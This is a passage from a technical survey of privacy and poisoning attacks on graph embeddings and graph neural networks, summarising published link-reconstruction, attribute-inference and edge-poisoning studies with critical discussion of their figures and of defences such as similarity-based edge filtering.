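| Network | DeepWalk | node2vec | NetSMF | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.531 (+20%) | 0.529 (+21%) | 0.608 (+18%) | 0.483 (+16%) |
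| Citeseer | 0.467 (+17%) | 0.502 (+22%) | 0.592 (+17%) | 0.465 (+15%) |
| Actor | 0.533 (+14%) | 0.374 (+31%) | 0.443 (+18%) | 0.308 (+22%) |
| Facebook | 0.456 (+5%) | 0.477 (+2%) | 0.476 (+6%) | 0.352 (+8%) |

For node2vec on Cora, the F1 of 0.529 comes from a precision of 0.506 and a recall of 0.554. For a paper with four links, the attacker would typically name about four and get two of them right. Fewer than one pair of papers in 600 is linked, so a link the attacker names is about 300 times as likely to be real as a random guess. In a social network, this accuracy would be a serious leak if the attacker wanted a shortlist of someone's contacts to investigate. But a named link would be weak evidence that two particular people know each other, because about half of the named links would be false.

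On Facebook, MNEMON hardly improved on nearest neighbours, and it was worse at reproducing the number of triangles in the graph. With node2vec vectors, the nearest-neighbour count was within 5 per cent of the real one, whereas MNEMON's was off by 55 per cent. Most of MNEMON's benefit on Citeseer seems to come from the autoencoder. In a test with DeepWalk-like scores, F1 rose from 0.398 with nearest neighbours to 0.443 after one run of the autoencoder, and to 0.468 with the adaptive distance and repeated rounds.

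*Finding MNEMON* calls the attack model-agnostic. The attacker never learns which method produced the vectors, but the attack assumes that linked nodes have similar vectors, and one of its training penalties enforces this. All four embedding methods in the tests have this property to some degree. The node2vec vectors used $q=4$. Grover and Leskovec had found that a high $q$ can group nodes by role instead of community, but the attack's F1 on Cora was almost the same for node2vec as for DeepWalk. An embedding that grouped nodes only by role would be a harder test.

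### Inverting a known method

An attacker who knows the embedding method can look for a graph that would have produced the released vectors. *DeepWalking Backwards* (Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues, 2021) does this for NetMF, the version of DeepWalk that factorises a matrix directly instead of sampling random walks. The paper assumes the attacker also knows the window size $T$ and the total number of edges.

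In an ideal case, the attacker can recover the graph exactly. Suppose the embedding has as many dimensions as the graph has nodes, so that it loses nothing, and the window grows without limit. Before NetMF replaces small entries, $T$ times its matrix then approaches

$$M_\infty=\mathrm{vol}(A)\,D^{-1/2}\left(\bar L^{+}-I\right)D^{-1/2}+J,$$

where $\bar L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ is the normalised Laplacian, $\bar L^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none), and $J$ is a matrix of ones. The attacker first solves

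$$(M_\infty-J)\,x=-\mathbf 1.$$

The solution is the list of node degrees divided by $\mathrm{vol}(A)$. The attacker knows $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ because it is twice the number of edges, and so can recover the degrees, then rearrange the formula for $M_\infty$ to get $\bar L$, and then $A$. The method requires a connected, non-bipartite graph with an invertible adjacency matrix. The six-node graph meets these conditions.

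The exact method works poorly on real embeddings, which have a finite window and far fewer dimensions than nodes, so Chanpuriya and colleagues also tried gradient descent. The attacker gives every pair of nodes a link probability, computes the NetMF matrix for those probabilities, and compares it with the matrix implied by the released vectors. The attacker then adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference while keeping the expected number of links correct. Finally, the attacker draws each link at random according to its probability.

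This search found graphs whose embeddings closely matched the original embeddings, but the graphs could be quite different from the original graphs. With few dimensions, the relative error $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_F/\lVert A\rVert_F$ between the true and recovered adjacency matrices was often near 1. For two graphs with the same number of edges, an error of 1 means that they share half of their edges, and an error of 1.41 means that they share none. The number of triangles could also be badly wrong. Communities were recovered much better. With 128 dimensions or more, the share of links leaving each of the largest communities was almost the same in both graphs.

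Chanpuriya and colleagues present these results as evidence that embeddings lose information about individual links. *Finding MNEMON* reports similar errors, such as 0.993 for node2vec on Cora, as evidence of a privacy risk. Both readings are reasonable, because an analyst who needs the exact graph has lost half of it, while someone who wants to keep a friendship secret still faces even odds of exposure.

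*Finding MNEMON* also tested the inversion search as a rival attack, and its F1 on Cora was at most 0.027. This says little about inversion, because the test gave the search random eigenvalues on the grounds that the attacker couldn't know the real ones. A NetMF embedding consists of eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. The attacker can therefore read the sizes from the lengths of the columns, and only the signs are missing. The test also applied the search to vectors from methods other than NetMF. (*Finding MNEMON* lists the exact degree of every node among the things this attack requires, but only the algorithm based on the ideal case takes them as an input.)

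### Finding a deleted user's friends

*Privacy Attacks on Network Embeddings* (Ellers, Cochez and colleagues, 2019) considers a user who leaves a social network and asks the company to erase their data, as European law allows. The company deletes the user's account, links and vector but keeps everyone else's vectors, which training had already adjusted to fit the deleted user's links.

The attacker has the remaining graph and the remaining vectors, and knows the embedding algorithm and its settings. The attack has four steps:

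1. Run the algorithm on the remaining graph to get vectors that the deleted user never influenced.
2. Compare the distance between each pair of users in the old and new vectors. Large changes around a user suggest a link to the deleted user.
3. Delete another user whose friends are known, retrain, and record how the distances change for friends and for others. Repeat this for several users.
4. Train a classifier on these examples and apply it to the changes from step 2.

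For each remaining user, the classifier's inputs are the number of distance changes in each of ten ranges and the user's number of links. Some of its success may come from the number of links, since users with many links are more likely to be friends with any given user.

Ellers and colleagues tested the attack on a sample of 2,000 Facebook users with 14,251 friendships. They tried to recover the friendships of 15 deleted users, five with few friends, five with a medium number and five with many. With node2vec, the area under the curve was 0.72, and on average 4.1 of the ten users the classifier ranked highest were friends of the deleted user. With HOPE, an embedding method that factorises a matrix of Katz similarities, the area was 0.91 and six of the ten were friends. HOPE produces nearly the same vectors every time, whereas node2vec's vectors vary between runs on the same graph. This random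 variation hides some of the changes the attacker is looking for. Averaging the distances over several runs made the attack on node2vec more effective.

The attack on HOPE worked well against users with few friends. The area under the curve for them was 1.00 after rounding, so their real friends ranked at or near the top of the list of candidates. Their top ten candidates included an average of only 1.2 real friends, compared with 8.4 for users with more friends, but many of them had only one friend, so the attack could not have found many more. These users were much better protected with node2vec, where the top ten contained none of their friends.

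This attacker needs far more than MNEMON's attacker, including the rest of the graph. The company has all of this, and so would an intruder who copied its files. Ellers and colleagues conclude that the company must retrain or substantially modify the embedding to erase the user completely.

### When closeness must reveal links, and when it cannot

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, asked when an attacker can recover links simply by comparing vectors. They analysed a graph network without nonlinear functions,

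$$H=\left((D+I)^{-1}(A+I)\right)^{L}XW,$$

in which each of the $L$ layers replaces a node's vector with the average of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The attacker sees only $H$ and declares two nodes linked if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least some threshold $\tau$.

The attack works even when friends are no more alike than strangers. Wu and colleagues showed this by giving every node random features unrelated to its links. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so all pairs of nodes look equally dissimilar before averaging. After averaging, the vectors of two linked nodes are similar because they include some of the same features.

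With perpendicular features and a single layer, nodes 1 and 2 of the six-node graph both get the average of the features of nodes 1, 2 and 3, so their similarity is 1. The similarity is 0.87 for the pair 1-3, 0.5 for the bridge 3-4, 0.29 for the unlinked pair 1-4 and zero for the pair 1-5. Any threshold between 0.29 and 0.5 recovers all seven edges.

Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for large random graphs in which each node has at most about $\log n$ neighbours. If the features have enough dimensions and the weight matrix $W$ doesn't distort them too much, then with probability at least $1-2/n^2$ there is a threshold for which the attacker misses no links, and the share of unlinked pairs wrongly declared linked is at most

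$$\frac{(C\log n)^{2L}}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. This share shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. The number of dimensions the proof requires is enormous, though. With one layer on a graph of Cora's size, it would be more than a hundred million even if $C$ were 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be unrealistic and attribute it to their method of proof.

Even if only a small share of unlinked pairs are mistaken for links, the number of false links can be large. The bound allows each node about $(C\log n)^{2L}$ false links, which can far exceed its number of real neighbours. Most of these false links are probably between nodes a few steps apart, whose averages overlap.

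The attack fails on dense graphs with a few large groups. Wu and colleagues studied the stochastic block model, a random graph in which two nodes are linked with probability $p$ if they belong to the same group and $q$ otherwise. If $p$ stays fixed as the graph grows, each node averages over a large part of its own group, so all nodes in the group get nearly the same vector, whether or not they are linked. For the values used in the experiments (three groups, $p=0.3$ and $q=0.05$), the theorem Wu and colleagues proved implies that the error rates for missed and false links add up to at least 0.075. This minimum is low, but it doesn't fall as the graph grows, and the experiments showed a clear limit on the attack's success for many depths and dimensions.

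Removing edge 1-2 from the six-node graph creates a smaller version of the same problem. Nodes 1 and 2 still share node 3 as a neighbour, which gives them a similarity of 0.5. The real link 3-4 has the same similarity, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

From a dense graph, the attacker learns who belongs to which group. Very few dimensions may be enough to reveal this. In an experiment with 600 nodes in three groups, *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024) found that DeepWalk separated the groups completely with a single number per node. Exposing group membership can itself be harmful if the groups are, for instance, political or religious.

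Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on eight real networks. The table shows the area under the curve for five of them, using cosine similarity between either the raw features or the vectors from a two-layer GCN.

| Basis of the comparison | Actor | Cora | Pubmed | Amazon products | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 0.447 | 0.803 | 0.876 | 0.520 | 0.959 |
| Vectors from an untrained GCN | 0.871 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.973 |
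| Vectors from a trained GCN | 0.785 | 0.978 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.951 |

For Actor and Amazon products, the features contained almost no information about the links, so nearly all of the leak came from averaging along the edges. On Reddit, an attacker who already had the features gained nothing from the trained GCN's vectors. Training reduced the leak on every network in the table. Wu and colleagues suggest that training distorts the weight matrix, which the theorem requires to be well behaved.

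The gap between the area under the curve of 0.978 for Cora and MNEMON's F1 of 0.483 for GCN vectors on the same network is probably due mainly to the different measures, although the two GCNs were also trained differently. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers and 5,429 links. If an attacker wrongly accepts just 1 per cent of the unlinked pairs, the result is about 36,600 false links, or nearly seven for every real one. Such errors barely lower the area under the curve but sharply reduce precision. Claims that an attack recovers a sparse graph almost perfectly therefore need a supporting precision figure.

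### Attributes and properties of the whole graph

The vectors may also reveal users' private attributes. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, tried to infer users' gender on Facebook and location on the music site LastFM. Their attacker trains an ordinary classifier on the vectors of other users whose gender or location is known, such as people with public profiles. With node2vec, the best classifiers had an F1 of 0.83 for location, which had 18 possible values. Their F1 for gender was only 0.61, which may be little better than guessing, since most users probably fall into two categories. With DeepWalk, the F1 for location was lower, at 0.65.

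Other attackers try to learn about a whole graph, such as a molecule, from a single vector that summarises it. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) showed that such a vector can reveal how many nodes and edges the graph has, its density, and whether it contains a particular subgraph. According to *Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Similarity Learning* (2022), attackers usually train for these attacks on other graphs whose properties they know.

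These attacks differ in what they require besides the released vectors:

| What the attacker infers | Auxiliary data | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A user's gender or location | Vectors and answers for other users | None |
| Whether a user was in the training graph, from the vectors | A few known members and non-members | None |
| Whether a user was in the training graph, from predictions | None, or a similar graph in one version | Yes |
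| Links, with a trained decoder | A similar graph, with its links | None |
| Properties of a whole graph | Similar graphs with known properties | Yes |

Auxiliary data does not guarantee a better attack. When Duddu and colleagues trained a decoder on one part of a network and used it to recover links in another, the area under the curve was 0.94 on Pubmed but only 0.65 on Cora and Citeseer. Their separate results for predicting individual links show the opposite pattern, with accuracies of 93 per cent on Citeseer, 91 per cent on Cora and 57 per cent on Pubmed. They don't explain the reversal, so neither set of figures is easy to interpret.

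### Attackers who can rerun the model or alter the data

Most of the attacks above rely on linked nodes being similar, but in some networks, links mainly join nodes with different labels. *Beyond Homophily*, from June 2026, found that labels are an unreliable guide to links in such networks. In models designed for these networks, the hidden vectors can reveal more about the links than the final predictions do.

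The MC-GRA attack requires the trained model's parameters. The attacker adjusts a guessed graph, much as Chanpuriya and colleagues do for NetMF, until the vectors the model computes from it match the leaked ones as closely as possible at each layer. A second version favours links between nodes with different predicted labels. Across nine datasets, the attack recovered links better than GraphMI, an earlier method that compares only the model's predictions with the labels. The largest relative gains were on networks whose links tend to join nodes with different labels.

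More information doesn't always help. *Beyond Homophily* found that averaging several leaked signals, such as features and hidden vectors, often barely improved recovery and sometimes made it worse. Wu and colleagues judged that two earlier attacks that used much more information did only marginally better than comparing vectors.

Some attackers change the data to make it leak more. Wu and colleagues mention one attack that alters node features and another that adds malicious nodes to the graph, both to recover links. In *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026) combined poisoning with inference to recover private features rather than links. They attacked a system with local differential privacy, like the one in *Devil's Hand*.

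For each feature, the user's device sends the server either −1, 0 or 1. It picks $m$ features at random and sends 0 for the rest. If a chosen feature has the value $x$, between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the device sends 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{e^{\epsilon/m}+1}+\frac{x-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\cdot\frac{e^{\epsilon/m}-1}{e^{\epsilon/m}+1},$$

and otherwise −1. Suppose features are either 0 or 1 and $\epsilon/m=1$. A feature with the value 1 then produces a 1 with probability 0.73, and a feature with the value 0 does so with probability 0.27. The server can never be sure which value the user had.

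Inference alone got nowhere. Varun and colleagues averaged the noisy reports of a user's neighbours, hoping that the noise would cancel out, but the result had almost no similarity to the user's true features. So they let an accomplice add

$$\frac{\alpha-\beta}{e^{\epsilon/m}-1}$$

to the targeted users' features before the device adds noise. In the example, this subtracts 0.58. A feature that was 0 now has no chance at all of producing a 1, while a feature that was 1 still produces one with probability 0.46. Whenever the server receives a 1, it knows for certain that the original value was 1.

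The reported success rates were 100 per cent on Cora and LastFM, 99.8 per cent on PubMed and 97.4 per cent on Facebook. These rates appear to measure how often a conclusion drawn from a 1 is correct, not the share of all features the server learns. The server learns nothing from a 0, and a −1 remains ambiguous.

The attack also requires a lot of access. The accomplice must change values on the user's device without being able to read them, and both the accomplice and the server must know the system's privacy settings. In this example, a device that checked the range before adding noise would stop the attack, because the altered value of −0.58 is outside the permitted range of 0 to 1.

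## Whether a poisoned graph harms models the attacker never saw

Keeping the embedding method secret protects a graph's owner only if a graph poisoned for one method does little harm to others. Researchers check this with a transfer test. They poison the graph once, using whatever model or formula the attacker has, then train several models from scratch on it and compare each one's score with its score on the clean graph. A fair test also includes a graph changed to the same extent by a cruder method, because some models lose accuracy after almost any change.

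### Removing edges chosen for DeepWalk

Bojchevski and Günnemann ran this test with their attack on DeepWalk's loss. They removed 250 or 500 edges from Cora and Citeseer, then trained six learners on each damaged graph. Two of the six were versions of DeepWalk, one factorising its matrix directly and the other training on sampled walks. Another, label propagation, spreads the known labels along the edges without computing vectors. For comparison, they also removed the same numbers of edges chosen by centrality. The table shows the change in each learner's F1 score for node classification, in per cent.

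| Edges removed | DeepWalk, factorised | DeepWalk, sampled | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 (3.1%), attack | −3.59 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 250, centrality | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.86 | −1.23 | −6.33 |
| Cora, 500 (6.3%), attack | −5.22 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Cora, 500, centrality | −0.71 | −1.22 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −2.69 | −0.64 |
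| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%), attack | −7.59 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 250, centrality | −0.40 | −1.16 | −0.26 | +0.11 | −1.08 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%), attack | −9.68 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |
| Citeseer, 500, centrality | −2.15 | −2.33 | −1.01 | +0.38 | −3.15 | −1.40 |

For every learner except the GCN, the attack did at least about twice as much damage as removal by centrality, and usually far more. On Cora, the attack harmed label propagation most, even though it was designed for DeepWalk. Label propagation relies entirely on paths to labelled nodes, so it may be especially sensitive to missing links.

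The GCN's results are harder to interpret. With 250 edges removed from Cora, the centrality method did nearly twice as much damage as the attack. With 500 removed, both did less damage than before, and the centrality method's damage fell to a tenth of its earlier level. Removing more edges should not reduce the damage, so these figures probably reflect random variation between training runs, or the 6.33 may be an error. The table has no margins of error, so we can't tell which. On Citeseer, the attack clearly did more damage to the GCN than the centrality method did, but the biggest difference required removing more than an eighth of all edges.

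Bojchevski and Günnemann conclude that their attack generalises to other models. The evidence is good for node2vec and spectral embedding, which use matrices closely related to DeepWalk's, but much weaker for the GCN. They also tested transfer only by removing edges, although adding edges had done more damage to DeepWalk on PolBlogs.

The one-flip tests by Chang and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Cora, Bojchevski and Günnemann's targeted attack did about three times as much damage to DeepWalk as a flip chosen by degree, but it did barely more damage than that flip to the GCN. Knowledge of DeepWalk therefore seems to have helped little against the GCN.

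Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepWalk's random sampling makes it more resistant to their attack than LINE, but their results support this only on Pubmed, where LINE lost nearly twice as much accuracy as DeepWalk. DeepWalk also lost more accuracy as its window setting increased from two steps to five, probably because a larger window lets more distant nodes influence each vector.

### Learners that also use text

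Many graphs contain text, such as the abstracts of papers or descriptions of products. Graph networks traditionally use simple features such as word counts, but some newer systems use a language model to turn each node's text into a vector. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 such systems, combining eight ways of using language models with three graph networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). This Ma is not the first author of the 2020 study of influential nodes. The language models, which include GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, are old by the standards of 2026.

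The attacker has the whole graph, all the text and the labels of some nodes, but does not know the victim model's architecture or parameters. Ma and colleagues used six attacks on edges. Nettack, SGA and NAG-R change up to five edges for each target node, and every target has more than ten edges. Metattack and PGA change up to 20 per cent of the edges across the graph, and the version of DICE that uses labels changes up to 40 per cent. The victim models then train on the altered edges and the original text.

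The next table shows accuracy after Metattack changed 20 per cent of the edges, with the share of the original accuracy lost in brackets. All figures are percentages. E5-Large is a fairly small language model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset. The preprints are computer science papers from 2023 or later.

| Victim | Cora | Pubmed | Amazon products | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
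| GCN, simple features | 74.6 (7.9) | 74.1 (14.0) | 63.8 (3.3) | 51.0 (11.6) |
| GCN, LLaMA-2 | 77.4 (5.2) | 73.1 (16.9) | 81.8 (2.3) | 64.8 (9.4) |
| GCN, E5-Large | 80.6 (4.5) | 84.7 (9.0) | 83.2 (2.0) | 70.0 (4.2) |
| GraphSAGE, simple features | 75.8 (5.3) | 80.1 (6.1) | 59.5 (4.5) | 51.6 (8.4) |
| GraphSAGE, E5-Large | 81.6 (2.6) | 93.9 (0.2) | 84.7 (0.3) | 71.9 (0.9) |

The share of accuracy lost is the better guide to robustness, because the systems with language models were often far more accurate to begin with. On Amazon products, E5-Large raised the GCN's accuracy from 66 to 85 per cent before any attack. Language models usually reduced the share lost as well, but on Pubmed the GCN lost more with LLaMA-2 than with simple features.

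The choice of graph network could matter even more than the text features. SGA estimates gradients on the part of the graph around each target. When it was used on the preprints with simple features, the GCN lost 64 per cent of its accuracy on the targets, GAT lost 22 per cent and GraphSAGE lost 12.5 per cent. Features from E5-Large reduced the GCN's loss to 43 per cent, but those from LLaMA-2 increased it to 68 per cent.

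Some attacks did not transfer at all. On Pubmed, the GCN with simple features scored 86.2 per cent both before the attack and after PGA had used its full budget of 20 per cent.

### What makes some victims sturdier

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well a node's text alone predicts its label. A false link matters less when the text already identifies the label. For each node in Pubmed, they found the nodes with the most similar text vectors and measured the share that had the same label. With three of the language-model methods, the share was above 91 per cent, and the GCN lost 7.5 to 9 per cent of its accuracy under Metattack. With the other five and with simple features, the share was 75 to 84 per cent, and the GCN lost 12.6 to 16.9 per cent.

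They attribute GraphSAGE's robustness to its design, which keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours' vectors, so false neighbours cannot overwhelm the node's own information. Another possible reason is that several of the attacks choose edges with a surrogate that is more like a GCN than like GraphSAGE. DICE uses no surrogate, so its results provide a rough check. With simple features, GraphSAGE lost about as much as the GCN on Cora and slightly more on Amazon products, but much less on Pubmed and the preprints. With E5-Large, it lost less on all four networks. Both explanations may be partly right.

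GraphSAGE is vulnerable to some attacks. The fake users created by He, Sun and colleagues harmed it more than they harmed GCN or GAT, and Kohli and Sikdar's injected nodes harmed it badly once those nodes had random features. An owner who chose GraphSAGE because it did well against edge flips would therefore be poorly protected against fake accounts.

The language models may have seen the older datasets during training, which would make their text vectors seem better than they are. Ma and colleagues tested this on the preprints, which are too recent for many of the models to have seen. They fine-tuned E5-Large with different amounts of test data mixed into its training data. More leaked data raised accuracy but hardly changed the share of accuracy lost under attack, and the advantage over simple features remained with no leaked data. However, simple features compared better with language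 models on the preprints than on the other datasets, so leakage may explain some of the language models' advantage on those datasets.

Changing the text was less effective than changing the edges. The text attacks introduced typing errors, replaced words or paraphrased sentences in the training data. With simple features, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the three networks by at most 7.9 per cent, compared with at most 15.5 per cent for Metattack. But changing the text as well as the edges can further reduce the accuracy of a system that relies on text. On Pubmed, adding paraphrased text to Metattack's edge changes lowered the GCN's accuracy from 84.7 to 77.1 per cent with E5-Large, but only from 74.1 to 73.4 per cent with simple features.

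### How much damage would defeat every learner

A transfer test covers only the learners someone runs, but for a simple random graph, a mathematical proof can cover every possible learner. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) studies a stochastic block model in which each of $n$ nodes joins one of two communities with equal probability. Two nodes are linked with probability $a/n$ if they are in the same community and $b/n$ if they are not. A node therefore has, on average, about $a/2$ links within its community and $b/2$ links to the other.

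In a large graph of this kind, a method that uses only the edges can recover the communities better than chance if

$$(a-b)^2>2(a+b).$$

Mossel and colleagues proved that when this condition fails (and $a+b>2$), no method can do better than chance even at telling whether two given nodes belong to the same community, regardless of computing time. Later work proved that efficient methods succeed whenever the condition holds.

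The condition comes from how evidence spreads along edges. Suppose someone reveals the communities of all the nodes $r$ steps from a given node. There are about $((a+b)/2)^r$ of them. Each step stays in the same community with probability $a/(a+b)$, so the correlation between the given node's community and that of a node $r$ steps away is $((a-b)/(a+b))^r$. When many weak clues are added up, the signal grows with their number and the noise with the square root of their number. The squared ratio of signal to noise is then

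$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right)^{2r}=\left(\frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)}\right)^{r}.$$

The evidence from nodes grows with their distance if the fraction in brackets on the right is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

With $a=8$ and $b=2$, an average node has four links inside its community and one outside. The condition holds because 36 is greater than 20. An attacker who knows the communities then moves 10 per cent of all edges, deleting random links inside communities and adding the same number of random links between them, so that $a=7$ and $b=3$. The average node still has five links, 3.5 of them inside its community, but the condition fails because 16 is less than 20. Because the attacker chose the edges at random, the poisoned graph is statistically the same as a fresh graph with $a=7$ and $b=3$, and the theorem applies to it. DeepWalk, spectral embedding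 and any future method that uses only the edges would all fail.

Mossel and colleagues also proved that below the threshold nobody can reliably distinguish such a graph from a random graph with no communities, so the owner could not tell from the poisoned graph alone that it once had communities.

The attacker does not need the full 10 per cent. Moving a share $\phi$ of the edges lowers $a-b$ by $2\phi(a+b)$ and leaves $a+b$ unchanged, so the smallest share that defeats every method is

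$$\phi=\frac{(a-b)-\sqrt{2(a+b)}}{2(a+b)},$$

or 7.6 per cent in the example. The same condition gives the cost of other kinds of edit:

| Edit to the graph with $a=8$, $b=2$ | Edges deleted (% of original) | Edges added (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Move links from inside communities to between them | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Only add links between communities | 0 | 12.6 |
| Only delete links inside communities | 20 | 0 |
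| Move random links to random pairs | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Adding false links requires the fewest flips. Only the attack in the last row is possible without knowing the communities, and it requires more than three times as many changes as the attack in the first row. An attacker could reduce that number by first estimating the communities, which is possible because the clean graph is above the threshold. Denser graphs are also harder to ruin. With ten times as many links ($a=80$, $b=20$), the attacker would have to move 23 per cent of all links from inside communities to between communities.

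The attacker in the first example would have to move 30 per cent of the edges, reaching $a=b=5$, to remove the communities entirely. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack, which leaves a plain random graph. The attack that moves fewer edges leaves the communities in place but makes them impossible to detect.

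### Smaller changes and worst-case attackers

An attacker who changes fewer edges than this can choose them to exploit a particular method. The first methods proved to work all the way down to the threshold are fragile because they count certain kinds of walks, and a few small, densely linked groups can distort the counts, as Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues explain in *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021). An attacker can make the output unrelated to the true communities by changing a share of edges that shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. A later spectral method was designed to resist attack, but *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024) notes that its guarantee covers only about $n^{c}$ changed edges for some small $c$, which is also a vanishing share. The same paper lists several stronger guarantees that followed.

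One of these is the 2021 paper's main theorem. For every graph model above the threshold, an attacker who knows the whole graph and its communities can change some fixed share of the edges in any way, and a suitable method will still beat chance. The method runs in polynomial time and uses only short walks, so each altered edge affects a limited number of them. The theorem does not give the size of the share. In the example, it is positive but below 7.6 per cent, at which point the right attack stops every method from beating chance.

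Whether a poisoned graph harms other models affects how much an attacker can do without knowing the victim's model. On a graph with a million nodes and 2.5 million edges, an attacker would need about 190,000 edge moves to defeat every method. An attacker who can change only a few hundred edges has to exploit a weakness of the owner's method, or one that many methods share.

A spammer usually controls accounts rather than scattered links, so Ding and colleagues (2023) let the attacker rewrite every link of a small share of the nodes. The owner could easily spot nodes with far too many links, so a careful attacker would replace each node's links with a similar number of false ones. The communities can still be recovered as long as the share of corrupted nodes is below a limit that depends only on how far the graph is above the threshold.

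Changes that strengthen a graph's communities can still make them harder to detect. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) considers an adversary who may only add links inside communities and delete links between them. These changes disturb regular patterns of random graphs, such as the distribution of degrees, on which some methods rely. Only some classes of method keep working after any number of such changes. According to Ding and colleagues' 2021 paper, strong adversaries of this kind raise the minimum number of links needed to recover the communities.

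All of these results concern learners that have only the edges. Known labels can make up for some of the lost evidence. In the graph with $a=7$ and $b=3$, a node has the same label as any given neighbour 70 per cent of the time, so a learner can still beat chance on nodes next to labelled ones. Text can help even more. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Pubmed, GraphSAGE with E5-Large lost only 0.01 per cent of its accuracy after DICE changed 40 per cent of the edges. Just above the threshold, a method may still be only slightly more accurate than chance.

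### When the right answer changes

No better answer can be worked out from the edges of the rewired graph, so the learner's failure is not a mistake in the usual sense. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, argue that many attacks on single nodes have the same problem. Researchers borrowed the idea of an adversarial example from image recognition, where a person can see that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody can check a large graph by eye, and most nodes have so few links that an attacker with a small budget can replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

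Suppose a new node joins a graph with $a=8$ and $b=2$ in which all the other labels are known. Each link to community A multiplies the odds that the node belongs to A rather than B by four, and each link to B divides them by four. (The missing links roughly cancel out if the communities are equally large.) If the node has three links to A and one to B, the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of A. If an attacker adds one link to B, the odds fall to 4 to 1, but A is still the better answer, so a learner that predicts B has been misled. A second false link makes the odds even. A third makes them 4 to 1 in favor of B, so a learner that predicts B is using the evidence correctly.

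Gosch and colleagues make this precise with a reference classifier $g$ that gives the best answer for any graph. Let $f$ be the learner, $G$ the clean graph and $G'$ the altered one, and consider one node that $f$ originally classifies correctly, so $f(G)=g(G)$. The altered graph is adversarial if

$$g(G')=g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad f(G')\neq g(G),$$

which means that the best answer stayed the same but the learner's answer changed. It is an over-robust example if

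$$g(G')\neq g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad f(G')=g(G),$$

which means that the best answer changed but the learner's did not. A learner that gives every node the same label can never have an adversarial example under this definition, but it is over-robust whenever the best answer changes. A low loss of accuracy under attack is therefore not always a good sign, because the learner may simply be ignoring the links.

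They tested several graph networks on random graphs with two communities and numerical node features, where they could calculate the best answer exactly. For most nodes, the usual budgets included many altered graphs in which the best answer had changed. Every network they tested was over-robust, and much of what researchers normally count as robustness was over-robustness. Keeping every node's degree the same doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can rewire an entire graph by repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges, as the four-flip swap did on a small scale in the six-node graph.

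These tests used evasion on newly added nodes, but the same concern applies to poisoning. Bojchevski and Günnemann's targeted attack would have allowed seven flips on the example node, though three are enough to change the best answer. Some of the nodes it caused to be mislabelled may have had links that really pointed to another subject.

One objection is that a node's true label usually doesn't depend on its links. A paper about genetics is still about genetics after someone adds false citations, and a fraudster who befriends honest customers is still a fraudster. The owner suffers the same loss whether or not a better answer was available. These are good reasons to keep counting such cases as successful attacks, but they should not count as evidence that a learner is badly designed.

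An attack that changes the best answer will transfer widely without exploiting any flaw, because every learner that uses the links well should change its answer too. Wide transfer points to a shared weakness when the best answer stays the same. On random graphs, a researcher can tell these cases apart by also testing the attack on the reference classifier. On Cora or Citeseer nobody knows the reference classifier, so the drops in Bojchevski and Günnemann's table may combine both effects.

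## Protecting the graph and the embeddings

Besides keeping the embedding method secret, a graph's owner can clean the graph before training, or train so that no single edge has much influence, to protect the accuracy of whatever uses the embeddings. The owner can also alter the vectors before release to protect the privacy of the people in the graph. Some of these defences depend on what the attacker knows, but a few work regardless.

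### Cleaning the graph

Most of the poisoning attacks described above add links between nodes that have little in common. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, use this to find false links in citation networks. (This Wu is not the first author of the 2024 study of when embeddings reveal links.) For each linked pair of papers, they compute the Jaccard similarity

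$$J=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ are the numbers that appear in only one of them. Two papers with 18 words each, three of them in common, have a similarity of 3/33, or 0.09. The owner deletes the edges with very low similarity, then trains as usual.

In one example on a version of Cora, Nettack targeted a paper with three links. It removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Even a very low similarity threshold would have caught both false links. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that the filter protected target nodes without reducing the GCN's accuracy.

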